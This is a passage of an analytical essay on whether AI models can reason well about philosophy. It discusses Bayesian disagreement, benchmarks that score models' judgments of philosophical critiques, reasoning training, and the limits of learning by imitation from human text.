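In ordinary cases, enough evidence makes the prior unimportant. Suppose one person thinks the odds are 999 to 1 against a coin having two heads, while another thinks the chances are even. The coin then lands heads 20 times in a row. Each toss is twice as likely to come up heads with a two-headed coin as with a fair one, so the tosses multiply the odds by 2 to the power of 20, or about a million. The first person now gives odds of about 1,050 to 1 in favour of two heads and the second about a million to one, so for practical purposes they agree.

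Suppose two people disagree about whether an insect's suffering matters morally. One gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour and the other 9 to 1 against. They could study insects for years and come to agree about everything insects feel. But if every observation is equally likely under both moral views, the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is always 1, and their odds never change. An argument might still persuade one of them, but they would first have to agree on what makes an argument persuasive.

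Philosophers may disagree about whether to trust their verdicts on particular cases or to prefer simple general principles. A philosopher who prefers simple principles might keep the theory that knowledge is justified true belief, and dismiss as a kind of illusion the verdict that someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock doesn't know the time. Decision theories raise the same difficulty. Causal and evidential decision theorists make different choices in Newcomb's problem, and each would approve of their own choice in hindsight. Neither would find an error by rechecking their reasoning.

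The argument shows that intelligence alone wouldn't guarantee good starting points, but ordinary training might still supply them. Models learn from human writing, so their starting points need not be random, and as Adelstein points out, today's models agree that pointless intense pain is bad. But that writing includes the work of many Kantians and many utilitarians, so having human-like starting points doesn't settle much about the surgeon case.

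A commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* suspected that there is no right way to do philosophy, just as there are no right preferences. Dai accepted that this was possible and wished that more people would study it. The practical problem would remain, because, as another commenter pointed out, if AI can't discover the right way to reason, people need to decide which ways they endorse before they delegate to systems smarter than they are. Competence would then partly mean reasoning as we would want, and we would have little reason to expect AI to do that unless someone worked to bring it about.

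### Tools borrowed from other fields

People manage to do some good philosophy even though the subject gives them little feedback. One explanation, suggested in an online discussion with Dai, is that they learn rules of thumb in areas where mistakes have consequences, then try them on questions about minds, values and knowledge. Some of the rules work there and many don't. On this view, a good philosopher has a good stock of rules, a sense of when to use each one, and some luck.

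The "Dutch book" argument is an example. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance of rain and also a 60% chance of no rain. She should be willing to pay $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains, and another $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if it doesn't. She has spent $120 and will get back $100 whether or not it rains. Bookmakers learn to avoid such mistakes because they cost them money. Philosophers adopted the idea to argue that any rational person's degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability.

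Socrates also argued by analogy when he discussed whether virtue is different for men and women. He pointed out that health and strength are much the same in both, and suggested that virtue might be as well. Such an analogy can mislead, because virtue may not resemble health in the way that matters.

On this account, a borrowed tool becomes less reliable the further a thinker takes it from where people tested it. The Sleeping Beauty problem shows how that can happen to the betting argument. Normally, the most that someone would pay for a $100 ticket is a good guide to how confident she is that it will win. Suppose Beauty can buy a ticket each time she wakes that pays $100 if the coin landed heads. After heads she buys one ticket and wins. After tails she buys two and loses both times. If each ticket costs *p* dollars, her average gain is

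½ × (100 − *p*) − ½ × 2*p* = 50 − 1.5*p*

which is zero when *p* is about $33. Thirders may take this to show that her confidence in heads should be 1/3. Halfers can answer that she should pay less than $50 only because she has to bet twice when she loses. If the experimenters let her bet only once per experiment, the break-even price is $50. Bookmakers never have to deal with customers whose number of bets depends on the result, so their experience can't decide which price reveals her confidence.

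Dai objected that the account doesn't fit how Dai came to philosophy. Dai became interested in probability, the idea of many universes and reasoning about one's own place in the world, and later helped develop a new decision theory. The only rule of thumb from a field with feedback that Dai could think of as a possible guide for that work was something like "computer science is cool, so let's try it on philosophy". A rule that vague can't explain detailed philosophical reasoning, and it wouldn't help someone trying to make an AI system competent at philosophy.

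This is a fair challenge, but Dai's memory isn't conclusive. People often can't say where their habits of thought came from. Someone who has worked in cryptography has had a lot of practice in a field where a careless assumption can have serious consequences, and Dai may have drawn on that practice without fully noticing.

Another commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* went much further on the need for feedback, arguing that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality, so starting a company might clear up more philosophical confusion than sitting and thinking. Physicists build particle accelerators to study the fundamentals of nature, and the commenter thought philosophers should expect to need something equally demanding. Dai asked which philosophical questions this approach had ever answered. The commenter replied that it had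 helped with practical decisions and with understanding one's own values. Those are real benefits, but it is hard to see how running a business would help answer a question like whether to take one box or two in Newcomb's problem.

If good philosophy depends on tools borrowed from other fields, a model trained on huge numbers of mathematical and programming problems may have a better set of them than any human. It would still need judgment about when those tools stop working. A powerful AI system may adopt a mistaken moral theory without running into the trouble that a scientist would soon face after deciding that 2 + 2 = 5.

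### The trouble with hands

In early 2024, image generators could produce beautiful landscapes but often drew people with six fingers or two thumbs on one hand. Dai (2024), in *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, suggested that AI might turn out to have a similarly conspicuous weakness in philosophy despite its many impressive abilities.

People had offered several explanations for the bad hands. A hand can take many poses, hold many objects and be seen from any angle, and a flat picture usually hides part of it. Hands also take up few pixels in most photographs, so errors in them counted little in training, even though people care a lot about them. Developers may also not have collected enough good pictures. Users had partly fixed the problem by running a second program to repair the hands afterwards, or by telling the generator to leave hands out, which oddly improved the hands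 that still appeared.

Dai thought that philosophy shared several of these problems. Good examples are scarce, they make up a small part of the training data, and a lot of bad writing is labelled "philosophy". But hands were always likely to be fixable, because developers could take more photographs, understood how hands work, and could see at once whether a new method had helped. Dai argued that none of this is true of philosophy.

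Some commenters doubted that hands were a special weakness. One suggested that the landscapes were just as bad, but that people are much better at noticing something odd about a hand. On that view, faces should have looked wrong too, since people are very sensitive to faces. Another commenter replied that generators had mastered faces years earlier, because a face nearly always has two eyes, a nose and a mouth in the same arrangement. Dai added that no human artist who could paint such good landscapes would get the number of fingers wrong. The weakness was probably real, but the first commenter's suggestion is worrying when applied to philosophy, where a model's work might contain errors as basic as a six-fingered hand that few readers would notice.

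The most important difference between the two cases is that almost anyone can spot a bad hand, and people agree about which hands are bad. One commenter said that philosophy has no such test, and no set of clear examples of good work to train on. Dai was unsure whether good examples exist but are hard to collect, or whether people can't identify them reliably enough to collect them. Developers could address the first problem by paying experts to find examples, but that wouldn't help much with the second.

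In a later comment that mentions models from early 2025, Dai wrote that AI-generated hands had become much better. But when Dai showed leading models of the time a picture containing eight fingers, three counted ten and another counted twelve. Those models are now well out of date, but the result shows that AI can get better at producing something while remaining bad at inspecting it. Ten is the usual number of fingers for a person, and a model could make a similar mistake in philosophy by giving the standard answer to a case with an unusual detail.

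Image generators' improvement at drawing hands gives limited support to people who expect weaknesses to disappear as models get better, because hands got special attention. One commenter had worked on an anime image generator whose team noticed the problem in 2019 or 2020 and released a collection of hand images in June 2020. By 2024 many other people were working on it, and users were rejecting pictures because of the hands. Either better general models or these targeted efforts may account for most of the improvement. In either case, everyone could see the flaw and had a reason to want it fixed.

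Another commenter expected the same to happen with philosophy, arguing that people wouldn't trust AI with philosophical decisions if it were bad at philosophy, just as they wouldn't employ it as a mathematician if it were bad at mathematics. There is some evidence that experts notice the worst cases. Strohmaier (2026), in *AI for Philosophy*, says that journals receive significant numbers of AI-generated papers of dubious quality, though he still expects AI to drive a significant portion of philosophical research eventually. Philosophy that is persuasive but wrong is a greater danger. Dai also fears that developers will optimise AI for persuasion, leaving people with no good defence against convincing but bad arguments.

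Dai complained in 2024 that more people were visibly working on how AI draws hands than on its philosophical reasoning. That has begun to change. *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers to help develop their models* (Mohammad, Detrow and Yu, 2026) reports that AI companies have been hiring philosophers in growing numbers. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes Pensatura, a system that Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros are building to answer philosophical questions. It uses AI to investigate sources, develop arguments and look for objections, and records each argument's premises and a claim about how they support the conclusion. The prototype can use Lean, a program that checks proofs, to confirm that a formalised conclusion follows from its premises, but somebody still has to judge whether the premises are true.

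## Whether skill at checkable problems carries over to philosophical argument

Developers can train a model on mathematics and code for as long as they like because a program can mark its answers. If that training also improves the model's judgment of arguments that no program can mark, the model will gain a good deal of philosophical skill without separate training in philosophy. To test this, researchers need a way to score models on questions without an answer key. They can use the dataset that contains the Aunt Dahlia argument, because experts can often agree about an objection even when they can't settle the question it bears on.

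### How to score a judge of arguments

The version that Cooper and colleagues described in September 2025 has 951 critiques of 442 positions. The positions come from sources including books, blogs, magazines and students' coursework, and language models wrote about half of the critiques. At least one expert gives each critique several ratings between 0 and 1. "Centrality" is how much the position would be weakened if the claims under attack were false. "Strength" is how far the critique refutes those claims. A strength of 0.5 means that someone who had fully believed them should now be about half as confident. Appeals to authority don't count, so replying to an argument for dualism with "most philosophers think dualism is false" gets a strength of 0. "Correctness" is the share of the critique that is true, and even an entirely true critique can miss the point. The experts also rate clarity,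 padding and whether the critique sticks to one issue, and give an overall rating.

The mistaken Aunt Dahlia critique was the one that found an "ought" in the premise about what she believes. The full ratings of both critiques were:

| Rating | Mistaken critique, three experts | Mistaken critique, Claude Opus 4 | Better critique, three experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
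| Strength | 0, 0, 0.1 | 0.9 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Correctness | 0.2, 0, 0 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Clarity | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 |
| Overall | 0, 0, 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95, 1, 1 |

Opus 4 and the experts agreed that the mistaken critique was clear and addressed a central part of the argument, but they disagreed about whether it was correct. Opus 4 noted in its written reasoning that the premise only describes what someone believes, but still concluded that it "smuggles in normative content". By the same reasoning, "my neighbour believes the Earth is flat" would contain a claim about the shape of the Earth. This was one of the model's largest mistakes on the dataset, and Cooper and colleagues call it fairly typical because the model reached a wrong conclusion without much thought. They found that including worked examples in prompts made models reason more thoroughly and avoid some, but not all, of these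 failures.

To score a model on the whole dataset, the researchers take pairs of critiques of the same position and check whether the model prefers the one the expert prefers. If the expert's overall ratings are 0.9 and 0.3, a model that ranks the critiques in the same order has a loss of 0, one that reverses them has a loss of 0.6, the difference between the ratings, and one that rates them equally has a loss of 0.3. Weighting mistakes by this difference makes sense because an expert who gives ratings of 0.45 and 0.43 has hardly any preference, so a model that reverses them has a loss of only 0.02. On the Aunt Dahlia pair, where the main rater gave 0 and 1, a reversal would give the maximum loss of 1. The researchers average the losses for each position and then average across positions.

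Only the order of the ratings matters here. A model that rated those two critiques 0.2 and 0.1 would have no loss, although it would be far too harsh on the good one. When the researchers instead measured the average squared error between models' overall ratings and the expert's, only a few of the strongest models did better than giving every critique the dataset's average of just over 0.3. Models in 2025 were apparently much better at telling which of two objections was better than at telling how good either one was. That is a serious weakness in a philosopher, who often has to judge whether a single objection is fatal.

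### Stronger models judge better

GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, had the lowest average loss, 0.080. OpenAI's o3-pro (0.083) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 (0.090) were close behind. Older models did worse, with losses of 0.146 for GPT-4o, 0.148 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.158 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Random ratings gave a loss of 0.173, and two small models, GPT-4.1 nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, did no better.

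A random judge gets each pair wrong half the time, so a judge who got every pair wrong would have twice the random judge's loss, or about 0.346. GPT-5's loss is 23% of that, which means it ranked a little over three-quarters of the pairs correctly when pairs with bigger differences count for more, compared with half for guessing. The margins of error are about 0.02 either way, too large to separate neighbours in the ranking but much smaller than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-4o.

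Within each company, newer models usually beat older ones, and larger models usually beat smaller ones. The ranking also resembles those from general test suites. The side effects of preference and safety training that Cooper and colleagues worried about didn't disrupt that pattern. These results support the view that philosophical skill comes with general capability. But companies change many things from one model to the next, including size, training text and human feedback, so the ranking doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from training on checkable problems.

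### Switching "thinking" on

Many recent models can "think" before they answer by writing out a long chain of reasoning. Developers teach them to do this mostly through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, says these long chains probably speed up general AI progress. If the habits learned this way were useful everywhere, thinking should also help a model rate philosophical critiques.

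Skill at checkable problems barely carried over to philosophical argument in 2025. Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models with and without thinking. In six pairs, they switched thinking on or off in a single model, and in the other four they used separate thinking and ordinary versions trained by the developers.

| Model | Loss without thinking | Loss with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.086 |
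| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.098 | 0.112 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.112 | 0.118 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.146 | 0.135 |
| Mistral Medium / Magistral Medium | 0.145 | 0.141 |
| Mistral Small / Magistral Small | 0.165 | 0.150 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.139 | 0.138 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.142 | 0.149 |

Thinking helped in six of the ten pairs, hurt in three and made no difference in one. The average improvement was about 0.001, compared with a gap of 0.093 between GPT-5 and a random judge. Cooper and colleagues found this a little surprising, because they believe that longer reasoning can improve the ratings. Their best guess is that developers train thinking mainly on mathematics and code, and that what models learn there doesn't generalise to conceptual questions.

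Comparing a model's scores with thinking on and off is a poor test of that claim, which may still be true. Claude Opus 4.1 has had the same training in both modes, so if training on mathematics had made it a better judge of arguments, both scores would have been higher. The difference between them shows the effect of extra time to think.

The models without thinking still reasoned before answering. Opus 4, for example, worked through the Aunt Dahlia critique step by step before it gave its ratings. So the experiment mostly compared some reasoning with more reasoning, and the extra reasoning may have been of little use on critiques that are often only a few sentences long.

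The four separately trained pairs come closer to testing the explanation, because the thinking versions had more training on checkable problems. On average, they improved on the ordinary versions by only about 0.003. This supports Cooper and colleagues somewhat, although the two versions in a pair may differ in other ways, and the ordinary version may have had some of this training too.

On the other side, GPT-5 and o3-pro, the two best judges in the ranking, both had heavy reasoning training. That training may have made them good judges, or they may have done well just because they were large, new and expensive. The evidence from OpenAI's o4-mini is also ambiguous, because it depends on the model used for comparison. o4-mini was far better at competition mathematics than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an October 2024 model without a thinking mode, yet their losses were almost identical, at 0.104 and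 0.103, which suggests that the skill didn't transfer. But o4-mini is a small model, and GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without reasoning training, had a higher loss of 0.128, which suggests that reasoning training did help.

A cleaner experiment would train one copy of a pretrained model on mathematics and code and give a second copy an equal amount of different training. Both would then rate the same critiques, once with long reasoning and once with short. If the first copy did better even with short reasoning, its training would have improved its judgment. If it did better only with long reasoning, it would have learned to make better use of long reasoning. If the copies did equally well, Cooper and colleagues' guess would look right, at least for that model.

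The 2025 results may also be out of date. The Claude models could use up to 10,000 tokens (word fragments) for thinking. According to Tillman, some recent models keep improving when given far more computing power for a task than they used on any task in training. Such a model might gain more from thinking hard about a philosophical argument than Claude Opus 4.1 did.

### A test of moral arguments

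Another test gives some independent evidence, along with a reason for caution about low scores. In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) took well-known arguments from encyclopedia articles on the main families of moral theory. They gave models either the premises or the conclusion and asked them to supply the other. For example, a model might see the conclusion that pleasure isn't the only thing worth having for its own sake, and have to find the premises. These are that if only pleasure and pain mattered, it would be irrational to refuse a machine that guaranteed its user a lifetime of pleasure while cutting her off from reality, and that refusing it isn't irrational.

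Twelve models all scored between 0.39 and 0.51 on F1, a measure with a maximum of 1 that is high only when a model finds most of the right claims and adds few wrong ones. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model famous for its mathematics, came last, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also reasons at length, came first. Reasoning training therefore did not guarantee success on this task.

The format contributed a lot to the low scores. Models often listed several conclusions when the answer key had one. They also lost marks for splitting a claim such as "deception and breaking promises are wrong" in two, even though both halves were right. In follow-up tests on newer models, telling Claude Opus 4.5 how many premises to find raised its score on those questions from 0.51 to 0.66. Removing the encyclopedia text barely lowered the models' scores and often raised them, presumably because the models already knew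 these famous arguments. So the test partly measures memory and guesswork about what the examiners want. It also has no human scores for comparison, and the AI model that did the marking agreed only moderately with a human marker. The test provides little evidence about how much mathematics helps with ethics, but it shows how a capable model can look incompetent for reasons unrelated to reasoning.

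### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

By August 2026, the dataset of rated critiques had grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions and been named LMCA, for Language Model Conceptual Argumentation. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines it with two other tests into a single score, the CRI. Random guessing scores 0, and a perfect result on all three tests would score 100.

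LMCA makes up 60% of the index. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the LMCA score is now the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100, so a perfect correlation would score 100. The 2025 figures used a ranking loss instead, so they aren't comparable with the new ones. Because the experts don't fully agree with one another, the team estimates that even an ideal judge would score only about 85.

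Another 20% comes from ACCoRD, which tests whether a model's beliefs and preferences fit together. Researchers might ask one copy of a model how likely it is that insects are conscious, and another how likely it is that they are conscious *and* that their suffering matters morally. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because the second claim includes the first. Models generated almost 14,000 checks of this general kind, but only the 567 that the researchers approved by hand count towards the index. Failing a check is a clear sign of a mistake, but passing is much weaker evidence of good reasoning, since a model that answered "50%" to both questions would pass.

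The last 20% comes from DTBench's 407 multiple-choice capability questions on decision theory. These test whether a model can reason correctly about situations in which someone can predict what it will do, as in Newcomb's problem, or in which it has to deal with near copies of itself. DTBench's questions about which decision theory a model favours don't count towards this 20%.

The estimated ceiling for the whole index follows from the weights:

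0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on 10 August 2026, at 73.6 ± 2.1. Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, got 98% of the decision theory questions right. If Opus 5 did about as well on them, it earned roughly 54 of the 71 points available from the other two tests. Models had little room left to improve on the decision theory questions, which have definite right answers, but more room on rating arguments and staying consistent. This pattern would be expected if models learn the checkable parts of philosophy sooner than the rest, although the decision theory questions may simply have been easier.

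The gap may close soon. CRI scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, with no sign of levelling off, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that models will begin to reach the ceiling on LMCA around August 2027.

The rise matches the trend in general AI capability. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread of short posts begun that year, points out that general capability started improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and has otherwise improved at a steady rate. Conceptual reasoning has therefore been improving throughout the period when developers trained heavily on checkable problems. This is consistent with such training helping with philosophy, but better pretraining alone could also explain the improvement over those two years.

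The results are harder to reconcile with williawa's (2026) claim, in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, that AI's relative weakness at conceptual reasoning is "almost orthogonal to overall capabilities", or nearly independent of them. If conceptual skill itself were independent of general capability, the CRI shouldn't have risen so steadily as companies released more capable models. But williawa's claim is about relative weakness, and a model can get better at philosophy every year while remaining worse at it than at programming.

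Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash are exceptions to the general pattern. Each was its company's best model on many other tests, but another model from the same company did better on the CRI. Fable 5 is a weaker exception because the model that beat it was Opus 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Opus 5 is better than Fable 5 at many tasks and came top of a broad index of general ability. The other two exceptions could mean that companies can improve a model's general performance without improving its conceptual reasoning equally, or they could reflect small differences between models that are close together on both scales.

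The August scores don't include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's announcement of that model, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that it solved 98% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of extremely difficult mathematics problems. Comparing this result with 73.6 out of 91 wouldn't show that AI is much better at mathematics than at philosophy, because the scores belong to different models and percentages on different tests aren't directly comparable. A CRI score for GPT-6 Astra would be more useful. If that score were no higher than the existing trend predicts, despite the model's near-perfect FrontierMath result, the case for strong transfer would look much weaker.

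### Whose judgment the models match

A high LMCA score means a model agrees with a handful of experts, and mostly with one of them. Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques. Other researchers independently rated some of the same critiques, and they agreed with Cooper considerably more than GPT-5 did. On a measure that combines most of the separate ratings, Caspar Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's initial ones by 0.139 on average, while GPT-5's differed by 0.208 on the same critiques.

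The team also had four to six people rate 52 critiques independently and then spend seven or eight hours discussing them. In the vast majority of cases, even large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less. In one case, raters with opposite views on whether a critique's conclusion was true still came to agree closely on how strong the critique was. This supports the dataset's premise that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions.

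A few disagreements remained. One concerned a critique of the view that only interference by others, and not poverty, can make people less free. The critique compares someone born without legs to someone whose government removes her legs at birth. Both have lived with the same limitation for as long as they can remember, so it seems odd to say that one is free to walk and the other isn't. Three raters gave this critique overall scores between 0.70 and 0.78, but Cooper gave it 0.35. The score depends largely on how odd the comparison seems, and more expertise won't settle that. A model that rated the critique highly would agree with the other three raters but still be wrong by Cooper's ratings.

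Cooper and colleagues suspect that a model could also do quite well just by noticing patterns in how the critiques are written. AI-written critiques in the dataset are usually weak, while the long ones that the researchers wrote themselves, in a distinctive style, are almost always strong. One way to check would be to rewrite all the critiques in the same style and see whether the scores fell. On the other hand, the test is harder for models than an ordinary collection of arguments would be, because the researchers deliberately added critiques on which their best AI judges disagreed and some that those judges had wrongly praised.

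A more basic problem is that the CRI scores models by their agreement with experts, so a model that spotted a real flaw everyone else had missed would score lower. The CRI can show models catching up with careful human philosophers, but it can't show whether models surpass them, as they may already have surpassed human experts in parts of mathematics.

The index also leaves out the writing of arguments. LMCA could be used to test this by having one model write a new critique of a position and another rate it after seeing several critiques that humans had already rated. The researchers say that this method gives fairly accurate ratings, and they hope to add it to the index. Their experience with model-written critiques in 2025 wasn't encouraging. Models sometimes made a correct point apparently by accident, then showed in the next few sentences that they hadn't understood it. Strohmaier's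 remark about the dubious AI-written papers reaching journals also suggests that models write arguments poorly, though the people who submit them may not be taking much care.

Even a good way of scoring written critiques would leave out some of the hardest philosophical work, such as thinking of new counterexamples. Most philosophers can see the force of a counterexample like Gettier's once someone has thought of it, and a model could be excellent at this without being able to come up with one itself.

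### Letting checkable questions choose the method

Carl Shulman, who studies the long-run effects of AI, has proposed a different use for checkable problems. As Bentham's Bulldog describes the plan, developers would train several superintelligent systems with different "epistemic constitutions", or broad approaches to forming beliefs. The systems might differ in how much weight they give to intuitions about particular cases, general principles, simplicity and close fit to the data, and in how they apply lessons from empirical questions to non-empirical ones. The developers would test all the systems on mathematics, science and forecasting, then rely on the best performers for questions that nobody can check.

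Shulman's plan takes deliberate effort, so any philosophical competence it produced would not have come by default. Its advantage over many other plans is that nobody has to recognize good philosophy. People or AI models grading philosophical essays can reward essays that repeat the graders' own mistakes. Shulman's plan instead bases grades on whether proofs are valid and predictions come true.

Relying on skill at checkable problems to carry over to philosophy assumes that the best way of forming beliefs about checkable questions is also the best way for other questions. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this plan is arguably the most promising one available, but admits that the assumption may be false. Success in science might come mostly from finding simple theories that fit the data, while success in ethics might depend on starting with the right intuitions.

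Suppose the system that does best in physics strongly prefers simple, general laws, and someone asks it whether a surgeon should secretly kill one patient to save five. "Do whatever produces the most well-being" is about as simple as a moral law can be, so the system may recommend the killing and dismiss our horror as an error. That might be the insight we were hoping for if moral truth is simple, but if it is complicated, choosing the system for its success in physics will have favored the wrong habits for ethics.

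Ties are a harder problem, because two systems could prove the same theorems and make the same forecasts but still disagree about insects' suffering or Newcomb's problem. No number of checkable questions would separate them. As Bentham's Bulldog describes it, developers could combine the views of the most successful systems so that no single system's quirks decided everything. This is a sensible precaution, but the combined view would depend on which constitutions the developers had thought to include. If nine of the ten most successful systems started out indifferent to insects, the combined view would probably give insects little weight.

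The experiments with thinking give a small reason for caution about assuming that the skill carries over. Working through a problem at length helped models enormously with mathematics and code, but in 2025 it barely improved their ratings of conceptual arguments. But models that were better at checkable tasks were usually also better judges of arguments, so success on checkable questions is still some guide.

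Developers could test the assumption before relying on it by ranking the constitutions on their results in science and forecasting, then on their results in judging the arguments in LMCA. If different constitutions came out on top, the plan would have a serious problem. If the same ones did, developers would have some reason to trust them on arguments that human experts can judge, though the plan is meant for questions that experts can't judge.

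## What a model can learn about philosophy from human writing

It is unclear whether training on checkable problems makes a model a better judge of arguments. Pretraining is a more obvious source of philosophical skill, because the text includes centuries of arguments about knowledge, minds and morals. But a model learns from that text by imitation, and pure imitation seems unable to make a model better than the people it imitates. This supposed limit, the imitation ceiling, exists under some conditions, so whether it limits the philosophical skill a model can gain from pretraining depends on whether philosophy meets them.

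### What pretraining rewards

In pretraining, a model sees a passage and gives a probability to each word that might come next. Training then adjusts it to reduce its cross-entropy, which measures how badly its probabilities fit the words that people actually wrote. If *p* is the true distribution of next words after a passage and *q* is the model's prediction, then

H(p, q) = −Σ p(w) log q(w) = H(p) + D(p ‖ q)

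H(p) is the entropy of the text, the unpredictability that would remain even for someone who knew exactly how often each word follows the words before it, and no model can reduce it. D(p ‖ q) is the divergence between the text's distribution p and the model's distribution q, which is zero when the two match and positive otherwise. A model therefore gets the best possible score by reproducing the human distribution exactly, with good and bad philosophy in the same proportions.

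Suppose 60% of the people who criticise the Aunt Dahlia argument make the mistaken objection, 40% make the good one, and each objection is a single word. A model that predicts this 60/40 split has a cross-entropy of 0.97 bits, which is the entropy of the split itself. A model that reasons better than most people and gives the good objection a probability of 90% has a cross-entropy of 2.05 bits, because its divergence from the text adds 1.08 bits. Pretraining would push the second model towards the 60/40 split.

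A model is more likely to write a careful sentence after a page of careful logic, so a user can get better philosophy from it by giving it a better opening. Predicting what a great philosopher will write next may also take a lot of understanding. But if people are equally likely to write a true sentence and a false one, pretraining does not make the model more likely to write the true one.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove an exact version of the ceiling in *Transcendence*. In their setup, experts answer the same kinds of question and contribute equally to the training data. A model learns perfectly from an unlimited supply of their answers, then draws its own answers according to the probabilities it predicts. Its average score will equal the average of the experts' scores, so if three experts would score 50, 60 and 90, the model will score about 67. The model therefore can't beat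 the best expert, and it will usually do worse.

The proof no longer applies if developers change how the model picks its answers, if some experts write more about what they know best, or if the model faces questions that none of the experts answered.

### Averaging out mistakes

The temperature setting controls how strongly a model favours its most likely words. At a temperature of 1, a model that gives an answer a probability of 60% produces it 60% of the time. Near 0, it produces that answer almost every time. Lowering the temperature is therefore much like holding a vote among the people who wrote the training data.

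Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess. They trained small models on move lists from a collection of about a billion online games, without giving them the rules. One model was trained only on games between players rated 1000 or below, a fairly weak level. At a temperature close to 0, it played at a rating of about 1500. A model trained on games between players rated up to 1300 also reached about 1500.

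Lowering the temperature raised the model's estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points per position on average, and most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Weak players often play reasonably until they make a terrible move at an important moment. Different players make different terrible moves, so the good move can still be the most common one.

A model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them. The researchers suggest that a 1000-rated player plays roughly like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that random mistakes don't account for the difference between a 1500-rated player and a 2000-rated one. The stronger players' moves were also less varied, so a vote had less noise to remove.

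The arithmetic of voting shows how much depends on the voters. Suppose eleven judges each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their mistakes are independent. At least six of them must be right for the majority to be right:

P(majority right) = Σ C(11, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 6 to 11, ≈ 0.75

The majority is right about 75% of the time, which is better than any of its members. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time, which is worse than any of them. With 101 judges, the figures are about 98% and 2%.

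Most subjects include both kinds of question. Suppose each judge has an 80% chance of being right on half of the questions and a 40% chance on the other half, where a wrong answer is tempting. Each judge is then right 60% of the time. A majority of eleven gets about 99% of the first half right and 25% of the second half, or 62% overall, so the vote hardly helps. A majority of several thousand judges would get nearly all of the first half right and nearly all of the second half wrong, so it would score about 50%, worse than a single judge.

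Philosophy surely has questions of both kinds. Different writers misread premises in different places, so a model trained on all of them may misread premises less often than most of them do. Other mistakes are common to nearly everyone. If Williamson is right that paradoxes come from mental shortcuts that all people use, a vote among writers won't remove the resulting mistakes. A model trained on everything philosophers published before 1963 would probably have answered that knowledge is justified true belief, and lowering its temperature would have made it give that answer more consistently.

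When a question has many possible answers, the right one can be the most common even if far fewer than half of people give it. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed this in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, using simulated experts who wrote about fictional people and places. Each expert knew only 20% of the facts and held random false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on the writing of 100 of these experts answered more than 80% of the questions correctly, because the experts' false answers were spread across many alternatives. Philosophers' mistakes, however, tend to gather around a few attractive theories, each with its own school of defenders.

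Voting also hides disagreement. If 51% of the writing on a question favours one answer, a model at a temperature near 0 may give that answer every time and sound as though the question were settled, when a good philosopher would say it was still open.

### Choosing a teacher and combining several

Even when most people share a misconception, a model can do better by learning from the few who don't. Abreu and colleagues found that this works if experts write mostly about what they know. In one experiment, each simulated expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, but was more likely to write about areas they knew well. With enough experts, the model's answers were almost perfect. Accuracy fell as the experts wrote more about subjects they didn't understand.

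For two experts, *a* and *b*, the researchers prove that a model can beat both only if

E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0

Here *r* is how well an expert answers a question, and *g* is the chance that a text on that question comes from that expert. In other words, each expert has to write more of the texts on the questions they answer better than the other expert.

In some areas of philosophy, the people who know the arguments best also write the most about them. Decision theorists, for example, know more about Newcomb's problem than most people do and write more about it. But a model learns from texts, so one person's hundred careless comments about free will may influence it more than another's single excellent paper. A user can get around this by asking the model to answer as a specialist would, provided some specialist knows the answer. Utilitarians, Kantians and sceptics all have specialists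 on whether moral claims can be true, and most of the difficulty is in deciding which of them to follow.

A model can also combine what different people know. Suppose one expert knows that Ann works for Acme, and another knows that Acme is based in Oslo. Neither can say which city Ann's employer is in, but a model that learned from both might. Abreu and colleagues tested a model on questions like this, after showing it 80,000 examples in which one expert knew both facts. It got 34% right, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies. Wording the facts in more varied ways raised its score to 37%. Letting the model write down the intermediate step raised the score to over 60%, since each step was then something that one expert knew.

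Some philosophical discoveries look like combinations of this kind. Bertrand Russell published his example of the stopped clock in 1948, but philosophers only began using it against the theory that knowledge is justified true belief after Gettier's paper in 1963. A model trained on the philosophy of 1950 would have had both the theory and the counterexample in its data. It might not have connected them, because that requires thinking to ask whether the clock is a problem for the theory.

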